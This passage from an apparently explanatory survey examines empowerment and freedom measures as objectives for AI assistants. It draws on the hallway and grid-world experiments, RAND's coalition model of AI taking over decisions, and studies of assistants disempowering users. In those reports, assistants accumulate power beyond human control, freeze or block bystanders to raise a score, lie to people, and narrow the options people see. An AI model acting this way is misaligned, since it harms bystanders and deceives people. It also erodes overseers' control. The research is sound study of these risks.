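The objective contains no term for the assistant's own power, so the assistant may become more powerful than the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham (2025) imagine a series of boxes full of switches that each control some aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The assistant hands over the switches they can read and opens the next box at once, because handing over the others would take time without helping anyone. If each box holds ten switches and people can read four of the labels,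 then after five boxes people control 20 switches and the assistant controls 30.

At first the assistant has no reason to use its switches, but it will flip them if it must do so to open the next box. If some switches could destroy the world, there is always some chance the assistant will flip one, because it picks its actions partly at random. It stops opening boxes once this risk outweighs the benefit, though it might still open another by mistake.

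Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether such power is a problem when people are gaining power too. As a safeguard, they suggest building into the world model a small chance that the assistant will stop working, or become corrupted and start to minimise people's power. An assistant that planned for this would have a reason not to let people depend on it, and probably also not to accumulate control that a corrupted version could misuse.

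### What has been tested

The only training experiment is in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper. A simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, but the assistant did not know which square. It first learned how a person would move towards each possible goal, then learned its own behaviour from how its actions affected her power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

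The experiment shows that the measure can produce useful help in a very small world, but it included only one person, so it did not test priority to the weakest. Du and colleagues had already freed a trapped simulated person with a simpler measure. Heitzig and Potham were unsure whether the second stage of learning would always settle on a stable policy in larger problems.

The 2026 paper adds no training experiments. The companion paper will report empirical tests, but it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

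## Whether one person's options can be measured apart from other people's

Heitzig and Potham compute each person's power separately and then combine the results. Economists who rank opportunity profiles do much the same. In an opportunity profile, Ana and Ben are each assumed to choose without affecting the other. That is reasonable if they are deciding whether to take a train with plenty of seats, but not if Ana's options depend on what Ben does, or on what an assistant does for one of them.

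Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, credits Prasanta Pattanaik with showing in 1994 that opportunity sets are not clearly defined when people interact, even in a simple economy where they only trade. Some economists have concluded that we should measure freedom in the whole situation instead of in a person's list of options. Most researchers on AI assistance still give each person a separate score, though other people's behaviour may affect it.

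### Two people and one narrow hallway

Suppose Ana and Ben stand at opposite ends of a hallway too narrow for two people to pass. Each can enter or wait, and they decide at the same moment.

| | Ben waits | Ben enters |
|---|---|---|
| Ana waits | Nobody gets through | Ben gets through |
| Ana enters | Ana gets through | They block each other |

Ana and Ben can each get through only if the other waits. A profile that considers each person alone would give them two options each, getting through or waiting. This suggests four combinations, but only three are possible because Ana and Ben can't both get through.

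In *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, Bervoets (2006) objects to trying to repair the lists by describing options more fully. If "getting through while Ben waits" were one of Ana's options, she would be choosing Ben's action as well as her own.

He also gives two examples in which a person's freedom changes although that person's list of options does not. In the first, a man relaxes by walking in a forest every weekend, until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. He can still walk there, but he now risks being shot. In the second, a country that has allowed only traditional medicine lets its doctors practise modern medicine too. Patients gain no new options, but they may live longer.

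### What a person can guarantee

Bervoets proposes ranking game forms instead of opportunity sets. A game form, such as the hallway table, specifies who is involved, what each of them can do, and which outcome follows from each combination of actions. It leaves out what people want, so it describes the rules of a situation but not what will happen.

Bervoets offers two ways to rank game forms for one person, using only that person's preferences. The Max rule ranks them by the best outcome that could occur. The MaxMin rule ranks them by the best outcome the person can guarantee, which is found by taking the worst outcome that could follow from each of the person's actions and picking the best of these. Suppose Ana most wants to get through and least wants to get stuck. The hallway is then worth as much to her as getting through under the Max rule, but only as much as staying put under the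 MaxMin rule, because she might get stuck if she enters.

Max and MaxMin share an axiom about a person's own actions, which implies that adding an inferior action doesn't change her freedom. They differ over other people's actions: under the axioms for Max, giving Ben another option never makes Ana less free, while under the axioms for MaxMin it never makes her freer. Both can be true only if Ben's options don't affect Ana's freedom. Bervoets points out that economists implicitly assume this when they measure a person's freedom by her own set alone.

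He thinks Max is too naive to measure freedom properly and MaxMin is more acceptable, but he criticises both for relying on a single outcome and for treating interaction as always good or always bad. Other people's freedom of speech fits neither assumption, since they may use it to inform us or to insult us. MaxMin is also a problematic goal for an assistant. An assistant that maximised what Ana can guarantee would have a reason to lock Ben in, because she can guarantee getting through the hallway if he can't enter it.

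Bervoets (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, counts outcomes without considering preferences. One of his rules counts how many outcomes could follow each of Ana's actions, depending on what others do, and ranks game forms by the smallest of these counts, where lower is better. If outcomes record only whether Ana gets through, waiting has one possible outcome, so she has the best possible score. If they also record whether Ben gets through, each of her actions has two possible outcomes, and her score is worse. The score therefore depends on how finely we list outcomes, as it does for opportunity sets. Someone with no choice also gets the best score if nobody else has a choice either, so Bervoets treats predictability as only one part of freedom.

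*A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* (Ahlert, 2010) reduces a game form to two sets for each person: the outcomes she can bring about and the outcomes she can prevent. Ana can make sure she stays put and can prevent herself from getting stuck, but she can't make sure she gets through. This again describes each person separately, but working out her two sets requires considering everything the others might do.

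### What a person can expect

Whether a person can guarantee an outcome doesn't depend on how likely others are to block it. If Ben rarely uses the hallway, Ana can rely on it in practice, even though she can't guarantee getting through. In *Freedom, Power, and Success*, Braham (2004) discusses measures that give a particular freedom a value between 0 and 1, based on how likely a person is to be able to exercise it. If Ben enters half the time, Ana's freedom to get through would be 0.5.

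Rommeswinkel combines a game form with information about how people behave in it. He measures a person's freedom by the mutual information between her strategies and the outcomes, which is also the basis of empowerment. The next table applies two of the earlier measures to the hallway. The only two outcomes are that Ana gets through or that she doesn't. For goal-attainment power, the possible goals are getting through and staying put, ζ = 2, and there is no discounting.

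| Chance that Ben enters | Ana's empowerment (bits) | Ana's goal-attainment power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Ana's separate list would show two options in every row. Rommeswinkel's measure is based on how often people actually take each action, so it would give her 0.31 bits if she and Ben each entered half the time.

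Rommeswinkel's main example is a simplified model of the buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. As he describes the law, no passenger had to give up a seat to another. In practice, drivers often made Black passengers stand so that white passengers could sit, and those who refused risked arrest and losing their jobs. A list of Rosa Parks's options would include both refusing and yielding, which makes her look freer than she was. Listing only lawful actions would leave out much of what the drivers did, while listing every possible action would include a passenger building her own vehicle. Rommeswinkel instead measures how often people in each role take each action, which takes into account that few passengers dared to refuse.

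Like effective empowerment, this measure gives predictable people a score of 0, so it doesn't distinguish someone who always walks because drivers mistreat her from someone who always walks because she enjoys it. The problem is less serious for roles, which Rommeswinkel sets out to measure, because if thousands of passengers always stand, it's unlikely that they all prefer standing.

### Why adding up the scores can favour locking someone in

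Rommeswinkel derives his measure from axioms about a planner choosing between institutions. One axiom concerns cases where a random process replaces some of a person's choices and selects each option as often as she did, so the outcomes are just as frequent as before but she no longer controls them. The axioms imply that the planner adds the expected value of the outcomes to the mutual information for each person, then sums these totals across people.

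This gives some support to an assistant that maximises joint empowerment, the sum of several people's empowerment. But maximising the sum can go wrong, as in the hallway example. If Ana and Ben each enter half the time, they have 0.31 bits each, or 0.62 in total. Locking Ben's door gives Ana 1 bit and leaves him with 0, so the total rises to 1.

Giving priority to the weakest doesn't necessarily prevent this. With ξ = 1, locking Ben in raises the aggregate in Heitzig and Potham's formula from −0.68 to −0.58. Ben has so little power while he and Ana get in each other's way that he loses only a third of a bit when locked in, while Ana gains two thirds of a bit. The assistant would leave the door open only if ξ were above about 2.25.

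A better solution is a rule that Ana goes first and Ben follows. With two turns instead of one, both can get through, and each has almost a full bit. This rule isn't on either person's list of options, so an assistant can find it only by considering how their actions fit together.

### Using a model of how other people behave

Heitzig and Potham also start from a game form, in which chance can affect what happens, and add a model of behaviour. Their model predicts what Ana would do under each possible goal, so unlike Rommeswinkel, they don't rely on how often she does each thing. She can have a high capability for going by train even if she always takes a taxi.

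The model can allow for people who predict one another incorrectly. In a version that Heitzig and Potham sketch in an appendix, a person sometimes follows habits that reflect social norms and at other times reasons imperfectly from beliefs about what others will do. People can adapt to what the assistant has already done, but not to its policy, which they can't observe. If people at the hallway habitually let whoever arrived first go first, Ana's capability would be high even though nothing guarantees she gets through.

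The capability formula averages other people's behaviour over their possible goals, which is harder to defend when people tend to want the same thing at the same time. Suppose Ana and Cara rely on the same hire car, and each would want it for only one of her ten possible goals. When Ana tries to get the car, Cara competes for it one time in ten, so Ana's capability is at least 0.9, as is Cara's. Both figures are correct as averages, but if a concert makes both of them want the car on the same evening, one will go without. An assistant that relied on the averages would overestimate how well one car serves them both.

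Averaging can also underestimate what people could do by cooperating. If Ana needs Ben's help to move a table, and he would lift it for only one of his ten goals, her capability is 0.1, even though she might ask him to help. The model can account for this only if it includes her request in the state of the world and predicts how he would respond.

Heitzig and Potham's individualism axiom requires the aggregate to depend only on each person's computed power. They acknowledge not having studied people's ability to influence one another's power, and think this needs both game theory and empirical work. Ben can obstruct Ana in the hallway, for example. If every state of the world is a possible goal, "Ana is stuck" is one of Ben's possible goals, so his ability to obstruct her adds to his power.

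### Experiments with a user and a bystander

In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (November 2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner test what happens when an assistant considers only one of two people. Their Disempower-Grid is a set of small simulated grid worlds where a user and a bystander move among walls and boxes. Each earns a reward for reaching a goal square, in some worlds only after touching a key. They can share the goal square, and neither's reward reduces the other's. They can't walk through each other, and only the assistant can move the boxes.

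The simulated people first learned to reach their goals alongside an assistant that acted at random. Yang and colleagues then fixed the people's behaviour and trained assistants that didn't know either person's goal. The four training objectives were an estimate of the user's empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance measure, and two measures of choice from Franzmeyer and colleagues.

| What the assistant could do | What happened in the example world |
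|---|---|
| Walk around, and push or pull boxes next to it | It freed the user but left a box blocking the bystander's hallway |
| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | It helped the user less, but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box without having a body of its own | It harmed the bystander, although it couldn't stand in anyone's way |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze the bystander more often as training went on |

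The bystander's loss of empowerment was statistically significant in all four worlds and under all four objectives. In the first world, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did.

The freezing is the most striking result because nobody trained the assistant to hinder the bystander. The way Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment may explain this. Their algorithm varies a person's first action, lets everyone move at random after that, and records where the person ends up. A bystander who wanders into the user's path weakens the link between the user's first action and final position. Freezing the bystander removes that interference, just as locking Ben's door raises Ana's empowerment in the hallway.

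Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first world by moving the key and the goals, leaving the walls, boxes and starting positions unchanged. In 106 of them, training the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment raised it and lowered the bystander's. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, where it prevented the assistant from pushing the box into a blocking position.

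The harm also occurred when the two people's goals were different, so it doesn't depend on their goals conflicting. The result doesn't show that such harm is common, because all 110 versions have the same floor plan, and an assistant that ignores goals is unlikely to act differently when only the goals move. Yang and colleagues designed the layouts by hand to include a bottleneck, and they note that the harm does not occur in every layout. They also started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible, though they say this isn't strictly necessary.

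The simulated bystanders could not complain or push the box back. Many real people could, which might reduce the harm, but some hospital patients could not.

### Adding the bystander's empowerment

The simplest remedy is joint empowerment, which van der Heiden and colleagues proposed in 2020 for coordinating several agents. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in the same 106 layouts. This largely prevented the harm, although they had expected it not to solve the problem fully.

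The paper reports that the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%. Its appendix counts 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, which would reverse the two percentages. Where empowerment rose, it was on average only about 2% higher than with an assistant that acted at random. In the other layouts, it was on average 0.6% lower. Because this is an average, it doesn't show that every bystander in those layouts was unharmed.

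Joint empowerment significantly raised the bystander's reward and lowered the user's, compared with an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment. The user's loss may have been avoidable. In the original layout, the assistant could have stepped aside, which would have helped the user without blocking the bystander, so part of the loss may come from the objective or the training. Both people still did better in that layout with joint empowerment than with a random assistant.

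The hallway example with Ana and Ben shows that maximizing the sum of people's empowerment won't always protect the bystander, because locking Ben in raises Ana's empowerment more than it lowers his. In Yang and colleagues' layouts, blocking the bystander evidently lowered the total. Yang and colleagues also warn that joint empowerment may be hard to apply with many bystanders, because the assistant needs to know what each of them can do.

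Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) are more optimistic in their earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, where they report developing and testing extensions of empowerment that help one person "without harming another". The one-page abstract doesn't describe these extensions or give any figures, so the later paper's evidence of a loss to the user should carry more weight. No independent replication of the experiments appears to have come out by early December 2026.

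### What people can do only together

Even a perfect model of each person's options can leave out what people could do as a group. Suppose Ana and Ben can't contact each other, each goes to either the station or a café, and we only care whether they meet. If Ben chooses at random, Ana has an even chance of meeting him wherever she goes, so her choice gives her 0 bits of control over the outcome. The same is true of Ben if Ana chooses at random. But if they can agree on a plan, together they have 1 bit of control, because they can decide whether they meet.

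Two people whose meeting depended on a coin toss would also have 0 bits each, even though Ana and Ben could control whether they met by coordinating and the other pair could not. An assistant that scored Ana and Ben separately, treating each as random when scoring the other, would measure no loss if it disabled their phones.

Voting raises a similar problem. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are travelling together and vote on whether to take the train or the car. The table gives each person's empowerment when the others vote at random, and the group's empowerment when all three act as a single agent.

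| How they decide | Ana | Ben | Cara | Sum | All three together | Smallest groups that can settle the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1 | Any two people |
| Ana decides | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Ana |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

An assistant that maximised the sum would give Ana the decision, although the three together have just as much control under a majority vote. With ξ = 1 and the two modes of travel as the only goals, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the vote a higher score (−1.42) than letting Ana decide (−2.17). A measure of what each person can guarantee alone ranks the vote no higher than the coin toss, because nobody can settle the outcome alone in either case.

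Social choice theorists describe group power with effectivity functions, which specify the sets of outcomes that each person or group can restrict the result to. Bervoets noted that theorists had used these functions to model rights, but knew of no way to compare game forms by how much effectivity people have.

Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that their approach could be extended by defining collective goals, computing how well each group can attain them, and basing the aggregate on the power of every group instead of only individuals. This would drop their individualism axiom. It would also require much more computation, since ten people form 1,023 possible groups and thirty people form more than a billion. A designer would have to decide which groups matter, such as families, committees or trade unions, and how to count people who belong to several.

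### Coalitions that include AI systems

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study power of this kind in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the policy research organisation RAND. Their model uses decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are (those that stop being decisive if any member leaves), and who belongs to them.

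Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara's committee adds two AI systems, each with a vote. Before the change, any two of the three people could settle a decision, so there were three minimal coalitions. Afterwards, any three of the five members can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions, only one of which consists entirely of people.

Each person's empowerment falls from 0.19 to 0.10 bits, again assuming that the other members vote at random. But it would fall by the same amount if the two new members were human. So individual scores can't show that AI systems now take part in most winning majorities, though a list of coalitions can.

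Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. The second is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have decision-making roles. The third is agenda control, in which an AI system shapes the alternatives that reach the people who decide. If the system removes the train from the list before Ana, Ben and Cara vote, all their coalitions can still settle the vote, but no coalition can choose the train. To detect this, an observer has to know which alternatives the system left out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that the people deciding would not know about the missing alternatives.

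The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The interpretation of this state depends on who is in the coalition. If every decision required everyone's agreement, the coalition would be the whole group, which is very different from a single AI system deciding everything.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions, and checks on whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. In June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" to assess such effects when a new AI model comes out.

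These metrics would not replace measures of individual opportunity, because a town's residents could lose the trains, cars and hallways they rely on even if every decisive coalition on its council remained entirely human.

### When separate measurement is good enough

Each person's options can be measured separately without error when nothing others might do affects what that person can bring about, which is Bervoets's condition. This condition is rarely met in full, but ignoring the interaction between people matters in practice only if it would change an assistant's decision.

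A designer can test this by recalculating Ana's score under several models of Ben's behaviour. In the hallway, her empowerment ranges from 0 to 1 bit depending on what he does, so a single figure isn't very useful. On a train with empty seats, her empowerment hardly changes. If the assistant would choose the same action under every plausible model of Ben, a separate score for Ana is good enough for that choice, as long as the action doesn't affect Ben.

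The designer can check that condition by measuring how each action changes the scores of people nearby, even if the assistant's objective ignores them. This check would have revealed the blocked hallway in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but it would miss the loss when Ana and Ben can no longer arrange to meet. To detect that loss, the designer has to compare what people control together with what each controls alone, at least for groups that often need to coordinate.

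Researchers also need to know how common bottlenecks are. They could sample the floor plans of real homes and hospitals, run the same assistants in them, and measure how often a bystander loses options. Disempower-Grid can generate random layouts, but it keeps only those in which boxes can trap the user, so the results would not show how common bottlenecks are in general. Trials with real people would show how often bystanders notice a problem and fix it themselves.

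Tests with one assistant can still mislead when many people use the same product. In a city with thousands of free restaurant tables, one booking leaves other diners' options almost unchanged, so an assistant that treats its effect on them as zero is almost right. If a hundred thousand assistants make the same assumption on the same Saturday evening, there may be no tables left. Measuring how often this happens would require simulations or booking records that include many assistants at once.

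## Whether a larger set always gives more room for action

Almost every measure discussed so far satisfies monotonicity, the axiom that adding an option never lowers a set's rank. Variance and effective empowerment violate it, so an assistant scored on either one could raise its score by removing useful options. But people sometimes choose badly from long menus, and sometimes want an option removed. An opportunity set also leaves out how a person reached her choice, which matters a great deal when an AI system is advising her.

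### When longer menus lead to worse choices

Psychologists speak of choice overload when a longer menu leaves people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with their choice. In an experiment published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a grocery store tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Of the customers who stopped at the table, 30% bought a jam when there were 6 and 3% when there were 24. In another of their experiments, people who picked from 30 chocolates rated their satisfaction at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people who picked from 6.

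Later research did not find a general effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. When Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in a German supermarket, he found no harm from the larger selection.

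The average hides large differences between experiments. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people with expertise or clear prior preferences tended to benefit from more options. Some of the experiments they analyzed also varied how hard the choice was. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the longer menu did harm.

| Choice | Easier version | Harder version |
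|---|---|---|
| 6 or 30 pencils | One attribute each: −0.12 | Six attributes each: 0.81 |
| 6 or 30 music players | Four attributes each: −0.28 | Nine attributes each: 0.54 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | No time pressure: 0.08 | Time pressure: 1.21 |

These samples were small (21 to 80 people each), but a larger meta-analysis supports the same conclusion. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) covers 99 observations of 7,202 people and identifies four factors that make overload more likely: a difficult task, options that are hard to compare, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and no firm intention to choose anything.

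Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that the usual test misses many cases. It detects overload only if people are less likely to choose something from the longer menu, but a longer menu should make them much more likely to. Suppose 12% of customers would buy a jam from a selection of six, and liking one jam is unrelated to liking another. About 40% should then buy from a selection of 24. If only 15% did, the long menu would have put off most of the expected buyers, but the usual test would show no overload.

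In their own experiment, Dean and colleagues had participants choose among sums of numbers written out in words, always with the choice of taking a default instead. On average, participants took the default less often from the full menu of twelve sums than from the short menus, so the usual comparison would have found no overload. But they took it more often from the full menu than from some of the short ones, which should not happen if people pick what they like best. The researchers deliberately chose a task likely to cause overload, so the result does not show how common overload is elsewhere.

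Having some choice can still be better than having none. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, a 2025 experiment, people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more satisfied with their decision than people who received only one.

### Wanting an option gone

Temptation gives a different reason to prefer a shorter menu. In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a model of someone who picks a menu now and an option from it later, as in Kreps's model, but who expects some of the options to tempt her. Each option x has a value u(x), which reflects what she wants when she picks the menu, and a temptation value v(x). A menu A is worth

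U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where both maxima run over the options in A. She ends up choosing the option with the highest sum of u and v. If that is not the most tempting option, she also pays a cost of self-control, equal to the difference between the two options' temptation values.

Suppose Ana is trying to save money. The train has a value of 6 and does not tempt her. A taxi has a value of 3 and a temptation value of 2 on a good day and 5 on a bad one.

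| Menu | Good day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| {train} | 6 | 6 |
| {train, taxi} | 4 | 3 |
| {taxi} | 3 | 3 |

On a good day she takes the train, but resisting the taxi lowers her utility by 2. On a bad day she gives in and takes the taxi, so also having the train on the menu doesn't help her. On both days she would rather have a menu with only the train, which violates monotonicity.

Gul and Pesendorfer replace monotonicity with a condition called set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. This rules out a preference for flexibility, such as when Ana prefers having both a train and a car to having either alone because she sometimes has luggage. People sometimes want flexibility and sometimes want to avoid temptation, so an assistant cannot tell from how many options a menu has whether its user would want another.

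### What these cases show about freedom

Defenders of monotonicity can reply that all of this concerns how well people do with their options, not how free they are. A customer facing 24 jams can still buy any of the original six. Foster similarly limits his claim about the benefits of larger sets to cases where the extra options have positive value and the added burden of deciding does not outweigh it. Van Hees's distinction between how much freedom a person has and how valuable it is leads to the same reply.

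The reply works well for cases of temptation. If Ana can delete her taxi app, she can choose between the menu with the taxi and the menu without it, so she has more options than someone stuck with either menu. Her wish to be rid of the taxi is therefore a reason to give her ways to commit to going without it, not a reason for an assistant to remove it on its own initiative.

It also works when the problem is effort. The participants who took the default could presumably have added up twelve sums, but many may not have thought it worth the trouble. Dean and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation of their data.

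The claim that a larger set always gives more room for action is weaker when a long menu prevents people from getting what they want. If Ana cannot find an option in a list of three hundred, she cannot use it, just as someone who cannot reach a polling station cannot use their right to vote. Anyone who measures freedom by what people can do in practice therefore has to allow for the possibility that adding options makes others harder to reach.

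### Building mistakes into the measure

Heitzig and Potham allow for it by modelling people's mistakes. Suppose a person faces k options, each of which attains a different goal. In their model, she gets the one she intended with probability

p = e^b / (e^b + k − 1)

The parameter b measures how reliably she picks the intended option. If b is 0, she picks at random, and if b is very large, she almost never makes a mistake. Under the goal-attainment measure, her power is log₂(k × p^ζ) bits, where ζ is the reliability parameter. The table uses b = 2 and ζ = 2 and leaves out discounting and coverage.

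| Options | Chance of getting the intended one | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 12 | 40% | 0.95 |
| 24 | 24% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 |

Power is highest when the number of options is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 6.4 here, so the best whole number is six. The capped counts that Foster derived stop rising after a certain number of options, but power falls after its peak. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would instead offer as many options as it could.

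The result depends heavily on ζ. If ζ were 1, every extra option would increase the person's power, however many mistakes she made. With ζ = 2, the recommended menu is so long that she gets the wrong option four times in ten. People who choose more reliably would get longer menus, so they too would fail almost half the time. That failure rate may be acceptable when someone is choosing jam, but not when she is choosing medicines. Raising ζ to 3 shortens the menu to three options and raises her chance of success to 79%.

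The formula also assumes that all the options are in a single list. With 36 options in one list, a person with b = 2 has only 0.13 bits of power. If the assistant sorts them into six groups of six, and she is equally reliable at picking a group and picking an option within it, she has 2.19 bits. So the result is better read as advice on how many options to show at once than as a limit on how many a person should have.

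### The cost of rating people as less capable

The best menu has 2 options for someone with b = 1, 6 for b = 2 and 19 for b = 3. An assistant will therefore offer fewer options to people it rates as less capable. If it assigned b = 1 to someone whose b was really 3, it would leave her with 0.86 bits of power instead of 2.40. An assistant that systematically underrated older people, or people writing in a second language, would shorten their menus and count this as helping them.

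The assistant might also be slow to discover its mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest estimating b from observation, and cite research that classifies mental workload from recordings of brain activity. But a goal-agnostic assistant does not know which option a person wanted, so it cannot easily tell her mistakes from her successes. It also cannot observe whether she could handle nineteen options if she sees only two.

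If b depends on the situation, the assistant also has an incentive in the other direction, because it can increase people's power by creating situations in which they choose well, for instance by explaining the options or giving them more time. Heitzig and Potham expect such an assistant to teach people useful skills. A designer could also require it to keep the full list one step away from any short menu, so that someone it underrated would need an extra step to reach an option but wouldn't lose it.

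### How a person came to choose

Even a perfect measure of what Jill can do leaves out how she came to choose her career. Foster describes a version of her life in which she becomes a teacher although she would have preferred civil engineering, and gives three ways this might have happened:

- **A manipulated agenda:** society removed engineering from her options because people thought it unsuitable for women.
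- **Manipulated preferences:** her village pressed her to adopt the wishes of a local chieftain.
- **A manipulated choice:** a government official chose for her.

Foster thinks such a process could change our view of the outcome even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway. Following Sen, he separates this process aspect of freedom from the opportunity aspect, which freedom rankings measure.

Empowerment still detects two of the three cases. It falls when Jill loses engineering, and it is zero if the official's decision does not depend on anything she does. But pressure that only changes what she wants leaves it unchanged, because her actions still have the same results. Goal-attainment power also misses this pressure, since Heitzig and Potham compute it over all possible goals, not just the one she has. An assistant scored on either measure therefore can't raise its score by teaching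 people to want less, but it also has no direct reason to leave their wants alone.

All three kinds of manipulation are easy for an AI assistant. Ana's assistant could leave the train off the list it shows her, persuade her that trains are for tourists, or book a car without asking her, and in each case the train would still run.

### Evidence from conversations and tests

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of how this happens in practice. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on four-level scales from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, which is a lenient test with only four levels.

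The researchers count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a person's real values are rarely clear from transcripts, the researchers mainly measure disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads to one of these outcomes. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's delusion, or write all of a user's romantic messages, which the user sends unchanged.

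Severe potential was rare. The most common form, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The researchers also found signs that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the assistant.

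Users' ratings were more often positive for conversations with moderate or severe potential than for conversations in general, which supports the researchers' warning about optimising assistants for short-term satisfaction.

In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency and tested 20 assistants on them. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each kind of behaviour, and another model graded the assistants' replies.

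| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out essential information | 12.8% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromic numbers, ahead of money | 41.6% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 30.7% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 38.7% |
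| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |

The assistants date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The grading is also debatable. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies, and the grading model's agreement with their average rating was 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was only 0.29 for encouraging learning.

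Both projects measure how assistants lead people to choose, not how many options people have. *Who's in Charge?* states that its definition "concerns outcomes, not capacities". In its example, someone asks an assistant to write a public comment about a local forest and submits text that misstates their view. They could still have written their own comment, so their opportunity set was as large as before.

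Protecting the process can even remove an option. An assistant that always declines to make decisions for users earns a high score on the benchmark, but a user who wants to hand over a decision cannot do so. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores.

### When a lie raises the score

Heitzig and Potham admit that their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make it harder for people to attain their goals.

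Suppose Ana and Ben share an electric car, and each would recharge it only if the other did too. Each correctly expects the other not to, so the battery is often flat. An assistant could tell each of them that the other always recharges it. If they believed this, both would start recharging it and would have a working car more often, so the assistant would score higher on the objective by lying.

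Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's power as the objective measures it. As a possible remedy, they suggest a penalty based on the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the assistant's model predicts. But this would not reliably prevent the lie about the car, because once Ana and Ben both recharge it, their beliefs are accurate and the gap has closed.

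### Correcting the measure or constraining the process

A designer could correct the measure so that a person counts as losing power when someone misleads her. Or the designer could forbid certain conduct, such as lying or acting without consent, even when it would raise the score. The car example favours a ban on lying, because the lie increases what both people can do, and measuring their abilities better would not change that.

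For subtler influence, the answer depends on whether manipulation reduces what people can do. Researchers could test this by having volunteers talk to an assistant that slants its advice, then assigning them goals at random and measuring how often they succeed. If slanted advice always lowered their success rate, a corrected measure could detect the manipulation. If it changed what they chose for themselves but not how well they pursued the assigned goals, only a separate constraint would protect them.

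Following people over time would also help settle the question. Someone who relies on an assistant's scripts for months may lose the ability to write a difficult message, and a measure of long-term power could detect that loss. *Who's in Charge?* could not test this because it examined each conversation in isolation.

For menu length, the important question is whether b is stable. Researchers could give people private goals, vary the number of options and the layout, and record how often each person gets what she wants. If each person's b stayed about the same, it would make sense to include it in the measure. If b varied mainly with layout and time pressure, as the experiments on overload suggest, a designer would do better to improve how the assistant presents the options and guarantee access to all of them.

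## How much one person may lose for another's gain

An assistant that knows exactly what its user, Ana, and a bystander, Ben, can each do still needs a rule for how much Ben may lose so that Ana can gain. The plausible rules often give different answers. To keep the numbers simple, we assume that every option is certain and distinct, so someone with n options has log₂ n bits of power.

In one situation, the assistant can leave Ana with 8 ways to travel and Ben with 2, written (8, 2), or arrange for them to have 5 and 4. In another, it has to choose between (16, 2) and (5, 5).

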